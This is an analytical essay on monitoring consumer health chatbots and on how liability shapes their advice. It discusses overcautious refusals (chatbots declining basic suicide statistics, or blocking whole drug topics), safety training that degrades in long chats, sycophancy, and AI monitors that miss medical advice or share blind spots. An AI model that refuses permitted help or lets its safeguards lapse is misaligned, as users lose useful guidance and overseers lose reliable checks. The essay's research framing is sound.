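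OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates have not changed, that is about 700,000 and 1.5 million people a week, with some overlap.

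These estimates are uncertain because they rely on imperfect detectors. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if none were suicidal, more than six times the rate OpenAI reported.

### What the detectors look for

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible threats of violence. Classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models and other tools flag a conversation or an account. Trained staff then review it in context, including the user's earlier behavior, because software may detect a worrying signal but miss what the person meant. The staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

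Detectors find only the problems they were built to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress in conversations. As a result, the company did not see how common disturbing conversations had become. A developer that searches for suicidal thoughts today could similarly overlook people who are stopping their heart medicine.

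Staffing is another weakness. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Alerts may also fail to reach anyone outside the company. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report of such a failure. Adults can name a trusted contact, but *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that setting this up may be difficult for someone in a crisis.

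### When danger builds up slowly

OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. The classifiers meant to block such answers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI published the post on August 26, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company.

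Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it added a way to connect separate chats, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026). A model trained for safety work writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them in later chats, but only for a limited time and only when they bear on a serious safety concern.

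In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, but the same method would also work for questions about medicines. The woman on metoprolol might ask about tiredness one week, how to split tablets the next, and whether she can start running a week after that. Each question looks harmless on its own. A detector that scores messages one at a time would miss the pattern, and so would a reviewer who saw only one of the three chats.

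### What a sample can rule out

If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. This estimate comes from a statistical rule called the rule of three. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* conversations contain no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample with no failures would be unlikely if the rate were higher. With 230 million conversations a week, a rate of 0.1% means 230,000 failures a week.

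Random samples are especially poor at finding rare harms. In the earlier example, 3,000 random conversations would include about three emergencies. If the chatbot mishandled one emergency in ten, the sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of including a mishandled one. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations that the detector had flagged, they would see about 260 emergencies, perhaps 26 of them mishandled.

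Flagged conversations, however, leave out the emergencies that the detector missed. Among the unflagged ones, only about one in 20,000 would be a missed emergency, so looking for them at random would be hopeless. Reviewers could search more cleverly:

- They could read more conversations about drugs that are dangerous to stop, such as heart and epilepsy medicines.
- They could look for users who argued with advice to seek care.
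- They could concentrate on very long conversations and on the days after a model update.

Reviewers can still estimate the overall failure rate if they read at least a few conversations from every group and know what fraction of each group they read. They could measure the detector's sensitivity separately by feeding it invented emergencies and counting how many it flags.

Developers already have people reading real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies to real users, sometimes with the whole conversation in front of them. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. These reviews are meant to improve the models. For example, OpenAI's contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. This probably makes advice better on average, but the company chooses the reviewers and decides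 what to publish, so it isn't the independent clinical review that the FDA has in mind.

Some monitoring uses set tests instead of users' conversations. Innolitics has proposed giving a device the same performance test every night, to detect when a supplier changes the underlying model without notice. If an update made a chatbot stop warning about sudden metoprolol withdrawal, a nightly test that included a question about this would reveal the fault by morning. That is much faster than waiting for injuries, but it can only find faults that somebody thought to test for.

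### One AI checking another

One way to read more conversations is to have another AI read them. According to Innolitics, which has long wanted the FDA to accept AI graders, the agency asks in its discussion paper whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Innolitics proposes having engineers, radiologists and a second AI model check the AI grader.

Tests by two organizations of their own AI graders suggest that AI can judge health conversations fairly well when it has clear criteria. When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, it reported that its grading model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. In early 2026, the mental health company Spring Health evaluated the AI judge in VERA-MH, its test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The judge's ratings of simulated conversations were about as close to the clinicians'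 consensus as individual clinicians' ratings were to each other.

An AI supervisor that works during the conversation has a harder task. In Google's g-AMIE study, a separate model checked every reply for individual medical advice, yet some advice got through in about one consultation in ten. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, its safety notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT wrongly treat someone as suicidal.

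AI graders can also repeat a flaw in their instructions thousands of times. This happened in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage study, where the graders' scale had no level for "today".

However, an AI supervisor could save human reviewers a lot of time. Suppose a second AI reads the 2.5 million alerts from the earlier example and dismisses 90% of the false ones, but also 5% of the real ones.

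| | Emergencies missed | Alerts left for people | Share that are real | Hours of review a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 11,500 | 2.5 million | 9% | 210,000 |
| Detector and second AI | 22,400 | 440,000 | 47% | 36,000 |

The second AI saves about five-sixths of the reviewers' time but nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies. That might still be worthwhile if tired reviewers would otherwise start to dismiss real alerts.

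Adding more AI supervisors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared many language models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. The FDA's idea that AI graders should be independent of the model's developer is sensible, but a grader from another company may still share many of the model's blind spots.

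Even a perfect supervisor would have only the text of the conversation. If the woman on metoprolol never mentions her angina, the chatbot's answer may look fine no matter how many AI models check it. It might also look fine to a doctor approving answers in a hurry, but the doctor could open her chart or phone her.

### Why few reports of harm arrive

Harm reports are the only kind of monitoring that starts from an injury, so they could reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Five cases of bromide poisoning in a month after chats about salt, for example, would suggest a pattern that a single case could not. For consumer chatbots, though, such reports are weak for several reasons.

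A conversation that ends after bad advice looks to the company much like one that ends because the user got what she needed. The user may not connect the harm to the advice either. If the woman stopped her tablets and had a heart attack, she would naturally blame her heart condition. Her cardiologist might suspect the missed tablets without ever hearing about the chatbot.

No one has to report the injury to the FDA either if the chatbot is not legally a medical device. If it is one, the manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the agency after learning that the chatbot may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries too, and patients can report voluntarily.

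Device reporting also has serious gaps. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that hospitals' reports to the FDA covered less than 1% of their device problems. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990. Regulators still can't calculate a rate of harm from reports, because they don't know how many injuries went unreported or exactly how many people used the product.

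Nonprescription drugs and dietary supplements may be a better model for chatbots, since people choose them without a professional's help. A 2006 law requires their labels to include an address or phone number for reporting problems. A company that receives a report of a serious reaction must send it to the FDA within 15 business days. A similar rule for chatbots would require a visible way for users and doctors to report harm. With the user's permission, each report could include the conversation and the version of the AI model, which would make it more informative than most drug reports.

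Reporting schemes made for AI only partly cover consumer advice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from anyone but depends heavily on news stories, so it catches dramatic cases much better than ordinary ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. As worded, this could include an injury from a chatbot's medical advice. The code of practice that many of these developers have signed gives them 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health. But the deadline starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so harm that it never connects to its model can go unreported.

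### People who want no record

Better monitoring usually means that more people or software will read what users write about their health. Some people ask a chatbot because they don't want a record. A teenager may be afraid that she is pregnant, or a pilot may worry that he would lose his license if he were treated for depression. Someone who uses illegal drugs may fear the police. If they expect a stranger to read the chat, they may ask nobody, or ask an internet forum where the advice is worse.

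NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. A monitoring system that alerted someone might have saved her, but if she had known about it, she might not have confided in ChatGPT either.

American privacy law protects these conversations less than many users probably assume. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that the United States has no general privacy law to cover what HIPAA leaves out. So each company sets most of its own privacy rules.

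Two other laws protect some of the health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users and the agency about a breach, which includes sharing data without the user's permission. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, became the first company penalized under the rule. It agreed to pay $1.5 million for sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google after promising to protect it. Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than they need to provide their service, and separate consent for most sharing. It also lets people sue.

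Neither law bans monitoring. GoodRx faced enforcement for passing data to advertising companies, not for checking its own product for danger. A chatbot developer could argue that detecting emergencies is part of providing a safe service. That argument would be harder to make for sending conversations to outside clinicians, the reviewers a regulator would trust most. The developer would do better to ask users for permission.

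European law puts more emphasis on informing users. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's top court has made the company that collects users' data responsible for informing them. Cox quotes someone who works with the prompts and doubts that users imagine a contractor reading them. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

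Supporters of monitoring can reply that refusing to monitor wouldn't give these users secrecy, because most chats already leave a record. OpenAI offers temporary chats and removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. But for several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case made the company keep many chats it would otherwise have deleted. It would be fairer to tell users that someone could read their chats than to protect their mistaken belief that nobody ever can.

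Developers can also monitor in ways that expose less of users' private information. Software can scan a message for danger and store nothing if it finds none. Short notes that expire, like OpenAI's safety summaries, reveal less than full transcripts. Reviewers can read conversations that users have agreed to share, and nightly tests need no user data. A developer could exempt temporary chats from all human reading unless someone's life seemed to be in danger, although some of the most frightened people use those chats and their conversations would then be monitored less.

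A fairly cheap study could measure how strongly monitoring puts people off. Researchers could randomly show volunteers different notices, such as "software checks this chat for emergencies" or "trained staff may read this chat", and compare how many people in each group went on to ask about drugs, sex or suicidal thoughts.

### Linking conversations to medical records

To learn how much monitoring misses, researchers need to know what happened to people after they closed the chat. Brodeur and colleagues tracked this for 100 patients, who had all given written consent and signed a HIPAA authorization. An independent team could run a much larger study by asking ChatGPT users with connected medical records to share those records and their health conversations.

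The team would look for emergency admissions, deaths and abandoned prescriptions in the weeks after each conversation. Clinicians would judge whether the chatbot's advice had contributed to any serious injury, which would often be difficult. If one conversation in 10,000 contributed to such an injury, a million conversations would include about 100 cases. The team could then check whether the detector had raised an alert in time and whether anyone had reported the harm. A hundred cases would be enough to distinguish a system that catches 90% of dangerous conversations from one that catches 60%.

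To compare the detector with a professional, other doctors who didn't know the outcomes would also have to read the conversations that led to injuries, mixed in with several thousand ordinary ones, and mark the answers they would have refused to approve. If the detector caught nearly as many of the dangerous conversations as the doctors did, with a manageable number of false alarms, monitoring could replace their review for that kind of advice. If the doctors caught far more, regulators would have good reason to keep a professional involved, at least for the riskiest questions.

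The doctors would see only the transcripts, so the study would underestimate how much a doctor could catch by phoning the patient. It would also depend on volunteers, and people who ask a chatbot because they want no record are the least likely to volunteer.

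## Does liability make advice safer or only more cautious?

Suppose a jury orders a developer to pay because its chatbot helped a woman stop taking metoprolol, a heart medicine. Supporters of liability hope that the next version will ask about heart disease and other medicines before it discusses stopping a drug. But the developer could instead have it say "I can't advise on prescription drugs, please see your doctor." That refusal would be cheaper to build and would prevent the next lawsuit just as well, but it would leave a woman like her less safe than the questions would.

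Liability gives developers a reason to make their chatbots refuse questions. A user can sue if bad advice injures her, but she has hardly any claim if the chatbot tells her nothing useful, and the developer doesn't pay for the scan if overcautious advice leads her to get one she doesn't need.

Invented numbers can illustrate when a developer would choose each response. Suppose an answer about medicines earns the developer 10 cents and is worth $20 to the average user. One answer in 100,000 contributes to an injury that costs $500,000, an average of $5 per answer. Asking the user questions before answering would cost the developer 1 cent per answer and prevent 80% of the injuries.

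| Share of injury costs the developer pays | Profit if it answers as before | Profit if it asks first | Profit if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¢ | 9¢ | 0 |
| 1% | 5¢ | 8¢ | 0 |
| All | –$4.90 | –91¢ | 0 |

With no liability, the developer doesn't ask. When it pays for 1% of the harm, asking is its most profitable choice. When it pays for all of the harm, it refuses to answer, and users lose help worth about $19 an answer, even after subtracting the injuries that would remain. The developer refuses because it earns so little of what the answer is worth. A service that charged $40 a consultation could pay for every injury and still make money.

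Liability may make a company's service both safer and more cautious. After families sued Character.AI, it added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The pop-ups left the service available, but the ban took it away from the users at the center of the lawsuits, some of whom presumably moved to other chatbots.

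### A chatbot that warns about pills and recommends tests

Chen and colleagues' experiment at a Chinese hospital is the best evidence on how a cautious chatbot affects care. It varied who had access to the chatbot, not what the chatbot advised, so it can't show directly how a less cautious one would have affected care.

The experiment ran in Sichuan province in June and early July 2025. Many of the patients were farmers, and appointments averaged about nine minutes. The researchers randomly selected 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during that period, then offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with those doctors, typically a day before the visit. The comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

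The chatbot usually brought up treatment on its own. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot discussed each in nearly 60% of its replies. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of those of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it discussed a diagnostic test, it recommended the test without any caution 94.5% of the time.

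Patients' care shifted in the same direction. Chen and colleagues estimate that using the chatbot cut the chance of a prescription by 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16 points. Being offered the chatbot had a much smaller average effect because most patients never used it. The changes were largest among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere. Total spending did not change significantly. Three to six months later, prescribing was back to normal, but tests were still slightly more common among patients who had been offered the chatbot.

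Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' interests. A developer whose chatbot recommends a drug may be blamed if the drug harms someone, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. To check whether their chatbot was unusual, the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions, but they recommended medicines without caution in only 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that the models would agree more closely on medicines if their caution reflected only the medical evidence.

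This shows that developers' choices matter, but not that fear of lawsuits drove them. A developer might warn about antibiotics because overuse breeds resistance. Some of the variation also comes from wording, because the researchers counted "the doctor may prescribe", a phrase GPT-4o used often, as a recommendation without caution. OpenAI's guidelines mention legal harm to the company, so the motive exists, but nobody has measured how much of the caution it explains.

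The extra tests may also have been worthwhile. A chatbot that recommended tests more readily might get the woman on metoprolol to have her pulse checked, which she needs.

### When the doctor pays for the AI's mistakes

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how liability changes the design and use of an AI tool. In the model, a doctor has to choose between two treatments, only one of which is right for the patient. If she is unsure, she can consult the tool, at some cost to the patient. She and the firm that makes the tool each earn a payment every time she uses it.

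The firm decides how accurate to make the tool for each of two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more for one group, for instance because there is less data about its members. The doctor bears a legal cost if the tool is less accurate for that group and she follows a wrong recommendation for one of its members. Luan and colleagues based this legal cost on a 2024 federal rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms and left out malpractice.

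Their equations imply that the doctor consults the tool for this share of patients in the disadvantaged group:

(2*ρ* − 1) − 2*k*/*b* − 2(1 − *ρ*)*L*/*b*

Here *ρ* is the tool's accuracy for the group, *b* is the value of the right treatment, *k* is the net cost of consulting the tool, and *L* is how much the legal cost matters to the doctor. Suppose *b* is 100 and *k* is 5. With 80% accuracy and no liability, the doctor consults the tool for 50% of these patients. If *L* rises to 50, she consults it for only 30%. But if the firm then raises accuracy to 90%, the share rises to 60%, because halving the tool's errors also halves the legal risk.

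The main result follows the same pattern. A little liability reduces use of the tool for the patients the rule is meant to protect, but more liability pushes the firm to improve accuracy for them, and use recovers. In the model, a regulator that requires equal accuracy for both groups can leave both worse off, partly because the firm may lower accuracy for the group that is cheaper to serve.

Heavy liability caused refusals in the invented chatbot example, but in this model it helps to restore use. The results differ because the firm in the model never pays for an injury. It loses fees when nervous doctors stop using its tool, so it gains by making the tool safer. A public chatbot is used without a doctor, so its developer pays for injuries itself and can avoid them by refusing the riskiest questions while the rest of its business continues. The model is therefore a better guide to AI in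 hospitals than to AI that advises the public directly.

### What lawsuits did to doctors

Doctors have faced the same choice for decades. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or avoiding patients mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and 93% said they practiced defensive medicine. About 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding patients with complicated problems.

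Studies of actual spending also find that liability leads to more spending on care, though the effect is smaller than in surveys, where doctors who dislike malpractice law may exaggerate. Kessler and McClellan (1996) found that limits on malpractice liability cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue, and found that these patients' inpatient care cost about 5% less and their outcomes were no worse.

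However, liability has sometimes made care safer. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped malpractice damages. In the 1980s, American anesthesiologists examined old malpractice claims and found that many patients were harmed because nobody noticed in time that they weren't breathing properly. Monitoring then improved, and deaths and insurance premiums fell, although other advances helped too.

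Chatbot developers could learn from claims in the same way. But a chatbot can refuse to help in the middle of a conversation, which a doctor can rarely do in the middle of treatment.

### After a chatbot refuses

There is little sign so far that lawsuits have made chatbots refuse ordinary health questions. The models that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 were, if anything, too quick to give advice. By 2025, models had almost stopped including disclaimers in their medical answers. Critics of liability would predict the opposite, though most of the suits against OpenAI came later.

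Chatbots refuse more often on sensitive subjects, and their refusals don't always match how dangerous the question is. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions. But Gemini often declined to give basic statistics, and ChatGPT usually declined to name good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. The models tested are now out of date, and there seems to be no comparable figure for current models across health questions in general.

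No published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse questions about drugs, where people turn after a refusal, or whether they end up better or worse off than people who get an answer explaining the dangers. Friends and internet forums are the likely alternatives, especially for someone who wants to hide illegal drug use from a doctor. After a regulator's order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, more people used tools for getting around such blocks (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). This suggests that some demand persists when access is blocked, but it isn't evidence about effects on health.

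A refusal can also be narrow. When Sam Nelson asked about taking a sedative on top of kratom, ChatGPT should have refused to suggest an amount, but it could still have explained that the combination can stop a person's breathing, listed the signs of an overdose and given him the number for Poison Control. A company worried only about lawsuits might find it simpler to block the whole subject.

### Whether injured users get paid

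A liable developer can't compensate anyone if it has no money. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after agreeing to settle five families' lawsuits earlier in the year. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company attributed its failure to high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause.

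Character.ai has more than $50 million in debt. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that a new company called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash. Disney would pay another $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court will consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

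According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyer would generally not be liable for harm the chatbots had already caused. Anyone with an unsettled injury claim would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and the company's other assets, including any insurance. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first, and most lawsuits against the company stop during the bankruptcy. Google joined the earlier settlements, but most small developers have no such partner for injured users to sue.

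A bankruptcy can also put the evidence at risk. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale of the startup's data because it includes chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. The company says it won't transfer those accounts to the buyer. That protects the children's privacy, but a family that has not yet sued may need the chats to prove its case, so somebody has to preserve them.

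Insurance could fill the gap, but many insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A health app's general liability policy with such an exclusion may not cover the app's most obvious risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower.

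Some specialists do sell AI insurance. In 2025, Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI performs worse than it did in initial tests. The policy is better suited to a chatbot that deteriorates after an update than to one that never asked about other medicines. Doctronic, a narrow medical service backed by doctors, has a malpractice policy that covers its AI.

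### Keeping the incentive and limiting the caution

A safe harbor protects a company from some lawsuits if the company meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would create one for developers that publish technical information about their models, but only when professionals use the tools. The bill relies on those professionals to catch mistakes, so it would not protect a company that advises the public directly.

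A safe harbor for public chatbots would need a different condition, such as passing an independent test of what users do after a conversation. To discourage excessive caution, the test would have to count it as a failure when a chatbot refuses a reasonable question or sends a healthy person to the emergency department. The protection should apply only to the version that passed, and a developer that hid a known fault should lose it.

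A safe harbor might change less than its supporters expect. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed official guidelines. Hardly any used the defense, and it had no clear effect on their practice. A safe harbor that did work would have a more serious drawback, because a person injured by the advice of a chatbot that had passed its tests might get no compensation.

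Compulsory insurance would avoid that problem and would also have helped Character.AI's users. Every developer of a health chatbot would have to carry enough insurance to pay serious claims, as drivers must in nearly every state. Insurers that charged less for safer products would reward developers whose chatbots ask users about other medicines they take. But insurers have few past claims to price from, and a single bad update could injure thousands of people at once. Insurers would also share developers' bias toward caution, since a chatbot that refuses everything generates no claims.

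No-fault compensation pays injured people without a lawsuit or proof that anyone was careless. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes New Zealand's scheme, which dates from 1974. Patients there can't sue for damages. Staff gather the evidence, and the scheme pays if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment. The money comes from a levy on workers and from general taxes. From 1992 to 2005, New Zealand required proof of medical error. Dropping that requirement gave more people access to compensation and raised the cost.

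Holm and colleagues favor such schemes for hospital AI because it is hard to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was at fault. They explicitly exclude AI that patients use directly. Fault is easier to assign there because no doctor or hospital shares it, but it is harder to establish what caused the harm. If the woman on metoprolol had a heart attack, a fund would still have to decide whether the chatbot's advice had contributed.

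The American vaccine program handles a similar problem with a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. A table for chatbots might include seizures that occur soon after a user followed a chatbot's plan for stopping an epilepsy drug, with the saved chat as evidence.

No-fault schemes can also weaken the incentive to prevent injuries, an objection that Holm and colleagues acknowledge. To preserve that incentive, developers could pay into the fund according to how many injuries it linked to their products. They could also pay more if their chatbots refused too many test questions that doctors considered safe to answer. A levy of one cent per user per week on a service with 300 million weekly health users would raise about $156 million a year, but nobody yet knows whether that would cover the injuries.

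### Measuring refusals as well as injuries

To tell whether liability makes advice safer or only more cautious, researchers would have to measure dangerous answers, refusals and needless referrals together. Liability would be making advice safer if dangerous answers fell while refusals and needless referrals stayed level, but only more cautious if dangerous answers fell just because the chatbot refused more questions.

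Researchers could test whether liability makes advice safer or only more cautious by using the European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They could put the same few thousand health questions to chatbots in Europe and the United States just before that date and every few months afterward. The set would need to include some questions that are safe to answer and some where the chatbot should advise the user to seek care. If developers make the same changes everywhere, comparing the two regions could miss the law's effect.

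A team could study what happens after a refusal by recruiting people with real questions about medicines or drugs and randomly assigning each person to one of two chatbots. One would decline and refer them elsewhere, and the other would explain the dangers and suggest what to do. The study would leave out emergencies and use only questions that current chatbots handle differently. Two days later, the team would ask where each person had gone next and what they had taken.

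Researchers could also repeat the Chinese experiment and vary the advice. Half of the users would get the normal chatbot, and the rest would get a version instructed to weigh medicines and tests evenly. Doctors who didn't know which version a patient had used would then judge whether each prescription and test was necessary.

Insurers and courts hold the remaining evidence. If companies had to send anonymous details of every settled claim to a public database, as anesthesiologists' insurers did voluntarily, researchers could see which faults injure people and whether companies fixed them in the next version of the chatbot or just stopped it from discussing the subject.
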